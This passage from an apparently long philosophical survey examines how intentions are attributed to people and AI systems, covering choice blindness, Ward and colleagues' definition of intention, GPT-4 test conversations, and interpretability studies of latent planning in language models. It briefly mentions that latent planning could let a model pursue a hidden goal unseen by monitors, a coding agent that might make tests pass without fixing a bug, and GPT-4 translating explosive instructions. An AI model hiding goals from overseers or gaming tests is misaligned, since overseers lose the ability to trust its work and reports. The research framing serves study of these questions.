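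This answer shows that a process inside the nervous system can be a source of a person's knowledge. But comparing a forward model with vision makes the woman's knowledge look more like perception than Anscombe would have accepted. The answer also resembles Paul's account, except that the woman's motor system, rather than the woman, predicts the movement from its cause. A defender of Anscombe can reply that the prediction also helps produce the movement, because her motor system uses it to correct her arm's path as it moves. To that extent, it meets Anscombe's condition that practical knowledge should help bring about what is known.

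The prediction still cannot be all of her practical knowledge, because it concerns positions and sensations over a fraction of a second, while she knows that she is opening a window to let in some air. Two people could make the same movement with the same forward models, one to let in air and the other to test the catch, and only their intentions would distinguish what they are doing. At most, then, the woman knows from a forward model that a movement is under way, and from her intention which action it belongs to. This fits the experiments, in which people were usually right about their goals even when they were badly wrong about what their hands were doing.

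### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about why they acted. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. In the rest, they usually explained why they had preferred the face in front of them. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

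Other researchers have repeated the experiment with varying results. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore chose faces on a computer and noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* also counted swaps that people mentioned only afterwards, and found that 60 participants detected about 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones.

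Detection can be much higher. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10% of swaps at the time, but more than half by a measure based on what they said afterwards. Children choosing between toys noticed between 51% and 63% at the time. The later reports are hard to interpret, because people who learn that there was a trick may wrongly think they noticed it, or may have noticed it and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants had ruled out politeness as an explanation for the original result.

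Choice blindness doesn't show that people are ignorant of what they are doing. A man who points to the face on the left knows that he is pointing to it. He goes wrong later about which face he chose and why, when he trusts the photograph in front of him over his memory. In the Singapore study, people were more likely to notice a swap when they had been certain of their choice, so many of the missed swaps may involve choices they had little reason to remember.

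The experiment does count against trusting the reasons people give after they have acted. The British Psychological Society reports that people explained swapped choices with as much emotion, detail and confidence as real ones. A man who says he picked a woman because of her earrings may be remembering what attracted him, or he may be looking for something attractive in a photograph he turned down a few seconds earlier. To tell which, we have to know which photograph he chose, because he could be just as sincere and detailed in either case.

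## Attributing intentions to artificial agents from their behaviour

An observer can learn an agent's reasons from its behaviour, even without trusting the agent's own account of them. If a shopper puts the butter back when he hears that his dinner guest has cancelled, he was probably buying it for the guest, even if he says otherwise. Researchers have tried to attribute intentions to artificial agents in a similar way, including agents that cannot give any account of their actions.

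### The intentional stance

Someone who takes what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those goals if its beliefs were true. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give Dennett's example of a chess program. It is much more practical for an opponent to predict the program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is under threat than by examining its code or circuits. Dennett applied this method to people, animals and machines, and the attribution is justified by how well it predicts and explains the behaviour.

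Philosophers disagree about what attributing an intention to an artificial agent implies about the agent itself. Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, count Dennett among the interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by them. An interpretationist could explain a chess program's moves by a plan to trap the king without finding a state inside the program that represents the plan.

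Critics think that too many things would have intentions on Dennett's view. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and described a chase, a fight and an escape. Dennett could answer that an attribution must help predict what happens next, not just come naturally to an observer.

Even successful prediction may be too weak a requirement for attributing an intention. Ned Block imagined a machine, called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges and giving the stored reply. We might predict its replies very well by supposing that it wanted to win an argument, although no such goal would affect which replies it gave. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not literally Blockheads,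 because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Block's machine still shows that behaviour alone cannot prove that an agent has an intention, if an intention is a state that guides what the agent does.

### Guaranteeing the outcome in advance

Attribution can be made more demanding by asking how an agent would behave if its circumstances were different. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define the intention with which an agent acts, like that of the woman who crosses a room to open a window. Roughly, an agent intends its action to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow without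 water.

The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a graph of causes and effects in which some variables stand for chance events, one for the agent's decision, and others for utility, a number that measures how well things turn out for the agent. A policy is a rule that selects a decision on the basis of what the agent observes. In simplified notation, an agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome O if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and an alternative policy π′, such that

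E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set than Y meets this condition. E[U] is expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y were going to happen anyway.

The full definition fixes each outcome only in certain settings, meaning ways the chance events might turn out, and it also keeps these settings to a minimum. Suppose an app recommends videos to keep people watching, and one user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The app does not intend to keep him watching on those nights, because the videos would keep playing no matter what it recommended.

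The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be, so what the agent intends depends on its beliefs. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome if, according to its own model, its choice of policy would not affect that outcome.

Another of their examples separates an intended effect from a side effect. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payment is worth 50 to Bob, the garage is worth 20, and his guilt about the car would subtract 5. If the garage burns for any reason, the insurer pays and the car is destroyed. Bob gets 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 by lighting the fire and 0 by leaving the garage alone. To see what he intends, we guarantee one outcome at a time and work out what he would get without lighting the fire.

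| Guaranteed outcome | Bob's utility if he does not light the fire | At least 25? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| The garage burns | 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −5 | No | No |

If both the payment and the loss of the car were guaranteed, Bob would get 45 by doing nothing. But guaranteeing the payment is enough by itself, so the car does not belong to a smallest set. The answer would be the same if Bob disliked Alice and counted the loss of her car as a gain of 10. Lighting the fire would then be worth 40 to him, and if only the loss of the car were guaranteed, doing nothing would give him just 10.

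This definition also handles the marathon runner better than Cohen and Levesque's logic did. She would still have her reason for running if her sneakers were guaranteed to wear out, whether or not a friend lent her another pair.

The definition refers to sets of outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none of which alone explains its choice. Suppose Alice gives 100 to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes, and each of these is worth 60 to her. Giving is worth 180 − 100 = 80. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth 60, so she would still give. With any two guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 120, so she would keep it. The smallest sets that would change her choice therefore contain two benefits each, and every benefit belongs to at least one of them, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend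 to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with giving but doesn't matter to her, because it never belongs to a smallest set.

An observer seldom knows an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition of intention. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone fixes that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always adopts the best policy for its circumstances and changes policy only to gain something. They acknowledge that the behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat seems to qualify, since it stops heating a room that a wood stove is already keeping warm.

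### Tests on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In earlier experiments, researchers trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, and another on levels with the coin in various places. Both agents ran to the right when the coin was there. But when researchers put the coin directly in front of them, the first agent still ran to the end of the level, while the second no longer headed there.

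Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin. Their definition requires checking every smaller set of outcomes, which they could not do. Strictly, then, they showed only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent to run to the end.

Ward and colleagues also held a few conversations with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make him seek help. In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, and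 continued if the user mentioned an apple.

The banana experiment is the better of the two because its comparison with an apple shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to the name of a fruit. The ambulance conversation has no such comparison, and news of an ambulance might change the advice for other reasons, perhaps because the user now seems to be taking the danger seriously.

The test gives an implausible result in a third conversation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Because guaranteeing that he had this knowledge changed the model's behaviour, a simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have led it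 to put avoiding harm above being helpful. They allow that, on the second explanation, GPT-4 may have intended to teach him after all.

On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a general problem in testing language models, because an experimenter fixes an outcome by changing the text, and the new words may affect the model in other ways. A more convincing test would use many wordings and include sentences that mention C-4 without implying that the user already knows how to make it.

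Other researchers have developed numerical measures. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines an "intention quotient" for agents whose actions have uncertain results, to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two more measures. MacDermott and colleagues, building on Dennett, measure how well a proposed utility function predicts a system's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues judge a language model relative to its abilities, so that it does not count as lacking a goal when it fails because the task is too hard for it. But an agent may also fail because it is mistaken about its situation, as the man at the pump would be if he chose the wrong pump. To detect such a mistake, we need evidence of how the agent represents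 its situation.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They gave it a square grid as text and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The text showed the whole grid, so the model never had to explore or remember what was out of sight.

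The researchers compared each move with the moves on a shortest route. The model chose one of those moves less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's success didn't depend on a familiar layout.

In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door. This took away any reason to fetch the key, much as guaranteeing an outcome takes away the reason to act for it in Ward and colleagues' definition. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect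 that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games, and that this association interfered with following its instructions. Someone who watched only the grids with doors would have had no reason to think the association was there.

To find out how the model represented a grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network. The probe used the model's activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square contained a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. Repeating this for every square produced a map. About 70% of the squares on these maps were correct. The maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often left out walls.

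Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the map. In those cases the model may have been moving sensibly towards the place where it represented the goal. If so, its mistakes came from representing the goal in the wrong place.

This is the most interesting result in the study, but there are reasons for caution. Only four moves are possible and more than one may be correct, so some mistakes would match an inaccurate map by chance. The maps accounted for 88.4% of mistakes on grids with few walls but only 37.4% in mazes, where the model made the most mistakes. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded maps, so the maps must have missed something that the model was using. The researchers think this is mainly because they reduced a blurred position to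 a single square. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but it also made it easier for a move to count as correct.

It is also unclear whether the map guided the moves. Millière and Buckner explain that decoding information from a network shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Showing use requires changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this by inserting activations from grids in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect. The model's choice of moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it output its move. The study therefore shows that the model's mistakes correlate with errors in the decoded map, but does not establish whether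 those errors caused the mistakes.

### Whether findings about internals need behaviour

Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model because they thought they could not tell from its behaviour whether it was pursuing a goal. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that findings about a model's internals also depend on behaviour. They criticise a method in which researchers list what beliefs or intentions typically do, search a model for an internal state that does those things, and conclude that it is a belief or an intention. Such a state may fit several descriptions equally well, and they think only the behaviour of the whole system in varied circumstances can show which is right.

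Bratman distinguishes between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan his defence on that basis without believing it. To find out whether she believes it, we could see how she treats him outside the courtroom, when something else is at stake. A probe may detect which sentences a model treats as true, but a model could treat a sentence as true whether it believes it or only accepts it.

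The philosopher Iwan Williams considered whether a language model's states that represent a word it has yet to write might be intentions. He doubted that they involve commitment, partly because a second possible rhyme went on influencing a line after the model had selected the first. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan. A traveller who plans to see a musical may book a hotel near a second theatre in case the musical is cancelled, and she is no less committed to the musical. This example shows that a model could be committed to one rhyme while another still influences the line, but it doesn't show that the model is committed. One could test this by blocking the preferred rhyme to see whether the model turns to the other, and by checking that it keeps to its first choice when nothing interferes.

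Friedman and Duede cite research on weakly electric fish as a precedent. Scientists first studied how the fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They later learned, from observing the fish catching prey, that prey produce more localised signals. When they applied signals of that kind, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

They recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The ambulance conversation is not a severe test, because GPT-4 might easily have changed its answer without intending to make the user seek help. The argument is persuasive as a case for more varied evidence, but it doesn't show that we can do without internal evidence. Blockhead would pass any behavioural test that its database covered, however severe, and we could find the database only by looking inside.

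### Stability and newer agents

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for representations but judge the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to one goal.

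Not every change is instability in this sense. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read about the question or debated it, their stated views shifted, and so did their choices, to match. A person might also change her mind after a debate and act accordingly. It would be more worrying if a model changed its choice because somebody had rephrased the question.

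Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the worry. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the outputs. The second reply is risky because almost any output could count as an attempt to please someone. It needs a test like the one Ward and colleagues propose, in which the user is already satisfied and the experimenter observes what the model does next.

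Newer agents provide better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents divide a large task into smaller ones, often write out a plan and follow it, run tests, and try something else when a step fails. This resembles how the traveller filled in her plan for New York, and it is much closer to what Bratman meant by intention than a single answer to a question about aspirin is.

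Goldstein and Levinstein still have three reservations: the user sets the agent's goal, the agent starts each session without memories of the last, and its behaviour reflects a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The origin of the goal matters least, since a shopper who follows a list his wife wrote still intends to buy what is on it. The lack of memory rules out long-term intentions but not an intention that lasts an afternoon, and an agent that saved its plan in a file could resume it the next day. The mixture of influences is a more serious problem because an agent that usually does what it was told may sometimes be following an old association instead, as the useless key illustrates.

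Coding agents also make it easier to meet Friedman and Duede's demand, because an experimenter can change an agent's circumstances in many ways while it works. She could complete one step of the agent's plan herself and see whether the agent skips it, or make a step impossible and see whether the agent finds another way to the same end.

### Whether the agent has to answer "Why?"

Anscombe's question "Why?" must have an answer that gives a reason. The agent usually gives that answer, but somebody else may supply it, so a machine that cannot answer may still have intentions. Anscombe attributed an intention to a stalking cat, which cannot say why it is crouching and creeping forward. We answer for it that it is after a bird. She held that this answer depends on the cat's seeing the bird and on what it does if it catches the bird.

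The same holds for the agent in CoinRun, which has no language. By moving the coin, researchers could find out why it was running to the right. One might still deny that it has intentions, perhaps because nothing suggests that it makes plans or rules out options that conflict with them. But that objection doesn't depend on its lack of language.

A fluent answer is not enough either. Blockhead could give an excellent reply to every "Why?", and the patient who said he was going to get a Coke gave a plausible but false one. Freire and colleagues recall ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum, whose users credited it with understanding because of superficial features of its replies. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with language models. Freire and colleagues respond that language models can become less accurate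 as a conversation goes on, and that a lasting impression may still be false.

An agent's answer is still useful because it gives an observer something to test. Suppose a coding agent says it is rewriting a function to fix a bug, although it might only be trying to make the program pass its tests. An experimenter could change the tests so that the program passes with the bug still in it, and make sure the agent has enough information to see this. If the agent then stops work, fixing the bug was probably not its reason for rewriting the function.

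## Plans inside language models

Observers can test a coding agent's statement of its plan, but a language model might also have a plan that it never states. Researchers call it latent planning when a model uses an internal representation of a later output to shape the outputs before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this could let a model pursue a hidden goal without alerting people who monitor what it writes.

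Much of the evidence that language models plan comes from rhyming couplets. The second line has to end with a particular sound, so a writer may do better by preparing for the last word from the start of the line. Experiments can show whether a model does this, but whether its preparation counts as an intention depends on how closely an intention has to resemble a human one.

### Five marks of an intention

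Iwan Williams made this comparison in a paper called *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which he explained in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. He took five marks of intention from the philosophy of action:

1. **Directive function.** An intention, like the shopper's list, is there to be carried out.
2. **Distance in time.** People can intend to snap their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
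3. **Abstraction.** A dancer may intend a precise series of movements, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job leaves nearly everything open.
4. **Commitment.** An intention settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
5. **Planning.** An intention guides later decisions, including decisions about means.

Williams draws heavily on Bratman's work on commitment and planning. He does not offer the five marks as a definition of intention. He doubts that "Do language models have intentions?" has a yes-or-no answer, because a state might have only some of the marks, or have them only to some degree. The marks also depend on one another. For example, someone who intends only to find a well-paid job has to plan because her intention is so abstract, and she cannot plan far without committing to one kind of job.

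### A vector for finding opposites

One of Williams's two candidates is the function vector, a state that encodes a task. If a prompt contains the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by the word "up", a language model will usually continue with "down", even if the prompt doesn't mention opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues looked for the activations responsible. For each of several tasks, they extracted a vector, a list of numbers that one can add to a model's activations.

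They then inserted the vector for opposites into a model while it processed the single word "common", with no examples in the prompt, and the model produced "rare". Other vectors made models translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries, and they worked with many different prompts.

Function vectors are abstract, in that the vector for opposites doesn't specify any particular word. They also seem to have a directive function, since inserting one causes the model to perform the task. The opposites vector may even pass Ward's test for directive representations, because it leads to the same kind of result through different outputs, such as "down" after "up" and "rare" after "common". But pressing the multiplication key on a calculator also gives different results for different numbers, and few people would say that the calculator intends to multiply. A function vector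 would be more like an intention if it had a role in planning, but Todd and colleagues did not study how one vector affects another.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Williams's other candidate comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one experiment, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

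The model could have improvised, producing one plausible word after another and choosing a rhyme only at the end, or it could have represented "rabbit" early and chosen the preceding words to lead to it. To find out which, the researchers used an additional network to break the model's activations down into features, components that ideally each correspond to one concept. They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had produced any of the second line. They call this an output feature because it makes the model more likely to produce a certain word.

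The researchers then changed the features and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", it ended the line with other rhymes much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit." The comparison with a starving animal also disappeared, so the feature had affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When they inserted a feature for "green", the model ended the line with "green", although that word neither rhymed nor suited the context.

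Williams thinks this is the best evidence of planning in his two cases. The researchers also found a feature for the sound needed for the rhyme, which activated the features for "rabbit", "habit" and other words ending in that sound. Williams compares this with the way an intention leads a person to look for means. The comparison is partly fair, but the model finds these words in a single step, whereas the traveller going to New York had to find a ticket, a train and a room, and fit each to the others.

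Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model. Because Anthropic has not released that model's internals, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on it. The method also requires training an additional network, which takes days on a powerful processor even for a model of modest size. Several researchers have therefore used simpler methods to look for latent planning in open models.

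### Why finding a later word is not enough

Training a probe to predict a later word from a model's present activations is not enough to show that the model planned that word. As with the maps decoded from the maze-solving model, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Even if it does, a state can cause a later word without any planning.

Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only counts up in twos. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, but counting in twos requires no plan. They also consider a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two words later. But it would have produced "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin played no part in choosing that word.

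Their definition therefore concerns what a representation causes. A model that has received n tokens is engaged in latent planning for a later word or concept t if it has a representation of t that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to output a context in which t fits.

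Requiring k to be greater than 1 ensures that at least one token comes before t. The "rabbit" feature meets both conditions, while the representation of Austin in the Texas example meets only the first.

Maar and colleagues define the same two terms slightly differently. Forward planning is forming an early representation of some property of a later word, such as its rhyme, and backward planning is using that representation to produce the words in between. They call planning successful if the representation affects which word appears and the words in between make that word more likely. Under this definition, a model, like a poet, can plan for the sound "-ight" without having chosen "light" or "night".

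### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The simplest test is whether a model plans one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can produce "an" for the right reason only if it already represents the noun.

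All the models did well when the correct article was "a", which is much more common than "an". The smallest two, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, produced "a" every time. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did progressively better on "an", but only the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

When a model had succeeded, the researchers then set features such as the one for "accountant" to zero, which made the model less likely to produce "an". When it had failed, they multiplied these features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly selected features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that required "a", perhaps because a model can get those right by default.

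Another task is harder to explain by supposing that the model treats a phrase like "an accountant" as a single long word. The model reads that there were five dogs and that four of them left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" before giving the number. Some of the smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They seem to have had the information they needed to choose the verb but been unable to use it in time.

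Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They changed each model's activations at the end of a question so that it would answer "whale" instead of "elephant". In all 23, the change also made "an" less common and "a" more common. They conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan, which looks inconsistent with the Qwen-3 results. But they chose easy questions and showed each model two sample answers, one with each article. They also measured whether an intervention shifted the model's choice of article, which could happen even if the model still often chose the wrong one. Together, the two studies suggest that small models have a weak version of a mechanism that works reliably only in larger ones.

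### Preparing for a rhyme

A couplet requires preparation over a longer distance. For their experiments on rhyme, Maar and colleagues collected first lines ending in ten different sounds. They averaged a model's activations at the last word of lines ending in one sound, did the same for another sound, and calculated a steering vector from the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for new sound − average for old sound)

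Researchers added a vector for a different rhyme to the model's activations at one token, then let the model write the second line. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector for "-ight" added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one.

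To test whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what remained. For example, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely even without the first line. All the models supplied a word with the right sound more often than chance, and larger models generally did better.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. The largest model rhymed about 60% of its couplets, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. When they weakened the features for the old sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning by their definition.

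To test for backward planning, the researchers took two versions of a second line, one that a model had written normally and one it had written while steered towards a new rhyme sound, and removed the last word of each. The model then completed both lines while being steered towards the new sound. If the earlier words in the steered line had led up to that sound, the model should have found a rhyme more often when completing that line, but it did about equally well with both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line without making them suit the new rhyme any better.

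The circuit analysis suggests why. The model usually begins the second line with little preparation. Near the end of the line, features that mark this position cause the model to draw on its activations at the end of the first line to get the rhyme sound. A person could also write this way, looking back at the previous line only when she needs a rhyme.

Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, but they may have measured different things. Maar and colleagues counted a line as preparing for its rhyme even if only the word or two before the rhyme did so. Hanna and Ameisen also found this kind of preparation in a minority of couplets, where their larger models activated a feature for a word such as "night" before producing "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like this at the start of short stories, the models often produced the word, and the larger ones sometimes built a suitable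 phrase around it. These results suggest that many models prepare for a rhyme over a few words, but evidence that they shape a whole line towards it is still rare outside Claude. Since planning improved with size in both studies, results from small models may not hold for much larger ones.

### Where the rhyme comes from

The steering experiments have another possible explanation. Most of them changed activations at the last word of the first line, usually in the early layers, where a model represents which word it has just received. Shifting those activations from "wing" towards "light" may only make the model continue as if it had read "light". If somebody changes the last word on a poet's page, her next line will probably change too, but this does not show that she had already planned a next line.

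Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate the two explanations. A model that plans before starting the second line might store its plan at the line break after the first. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, and tested them on another 200. The probes did well, especially with larger models. But in ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

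They then tested whether models used this information. For example, they prepared two versions of a line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". While a model was continuing the first version, they replaced its activations at one token with those from the second, and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of 100 attempts in which replacing the activations in every layer changed the rhyme.

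| Model and parameters | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

In 13 of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested, changing the line break altered the rhyme at most 7% of the time, although probes could find the rhyme there in the larger of these models. The 13 models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. The exception was the Gemma-3 model with 27 billion parameters. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the largest Llama-3 model has more than twice as many parameters as this Gemma-3 model.

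In the exception, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Replacing activations at the last word changes the rhyme in early layers but stops working around layer 30. At about the same point, replacing them at the line break starts to work, and it succeeds up to 63% of the time, at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, parts of the network that copy information from one token to another. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of attempts.

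These results rest on five pairs of lines, so the percentages are uncertain. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that a state might affect the output when an experimenter inserts it but matter little when the model works normally. Maar and colleagues have some evidence on this. They prevented the same Gemma-3 model from using the line break while it wrote, and it still rhymed well. It also rhymed without using the last word, and failed only when it could use neither. So the model uses what it has stored at the line break but doesn't depend on it.

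Maar and colleagues could also steer a Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters at the line break, so the exception is not unique among open models. Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" feature at the line break too, but they did not analyse the last word of the first line, so their results don't show whether Claude could also have found its rhyme by going back to "grab it".

### The same state in reading and in writing

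Williams raises a problem about directive function that remains even when an intervention succeeds. A language model processes the whole prompt before it produces any output, so a feature for "rabbit" that becomes active in the middle of the prompt cannot yet be directing output. It may instead be helping the model represent the text.

Suppose a user pastes in both lines of the couplet and asks the model for its opinion. At the end of the first line, the model may be in the same state as when it wrote the poem itself. But the second line already exists, so the state resembles a reader's guess about how that line will end. If it ends in "habit" and the model's state pointed to another word, the mistake is in the guess and not in the poem. So the same activations may be more like the detective's list when the model is reading and more like the shopper's list when it is writing.

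Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features seem simply to represent the planned word and are not specific to planning, so the features alone do not settle whether they describe or direct. The feature for "accountant" would presumably also be active while a model read an article about accountants. If anything makes such a feature directive, it is how the rest of the network uses it at the time. Shea and Millikan allow that one state can both describe and direct, so a double role is no reason to deny that the feature directs the output while the model is writing. But because of that double role, experimenters have to intervene while the model is writing, and finding the feature active during a prompt is not evidence of an intention.

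How a model learned also matters on theories like Millikan's, which explain what a state is for by its history. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in texts that people have written. Williams points out that a state could have survived this training because it helped to predict other people's words, and that its power to direct the model's own words might be a side effect. Later training, in which the model produces text and developers reward good results, could give the same state a directive function in the fuller sense.

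Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this difference affects how well models plan. When a model is trained to predict text, failing to produce "an" doesn't affect its next prediction, because the training text supplies "an" anyway. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so it benefits more from preparing. If they are right, models with more training on their own outputs should show more backward planning, and there should be a stronger case for calling their planning features directive.

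### Whether anything settles the rhyme

Williams thinks that language models fall furthest short on commitment. At the end of the carrot line, features for "rabbit", "habit" and other candidates are active together, and they all influence the words that follow. Near the end of the next line, the model gives each possible next word a probability, and a further step draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model might end the line with "rabbit" in seven attempts out of ten. Williams concludes that these features bias the outcome but do not determine it. He suspects that the cause is fundamental to how the networks work, because many features are always active at once and a bias is good enough for the task.

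The random draw is the weaker part of this argument. Experimenters can remove it by always taking the most probable word, as Hanna and Ameisen did with their couplets, but it would be odd if that setting made a model more committed. People can also commit to a choice made by chance. A traveller with two equally good trains could toss a coin, then commit to the train it picks by buying the ticket and ignoring the other train. Her commitment depends on what she does after the toss. In the couplet, the draw that selects "rabbit" comes at the end of the line, too late to guide the line's other words.

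The other part of the argument concerns the features that are active together. Friedman and Duede point out that a committed person may still keep a backup plan. But a traveller normally doesn't let her backup plan influence which theatre she walks to, whereas the rhyme words all influence the same line at the same time. So Williams seems right about these features, unless someone finds another state that selects among them.

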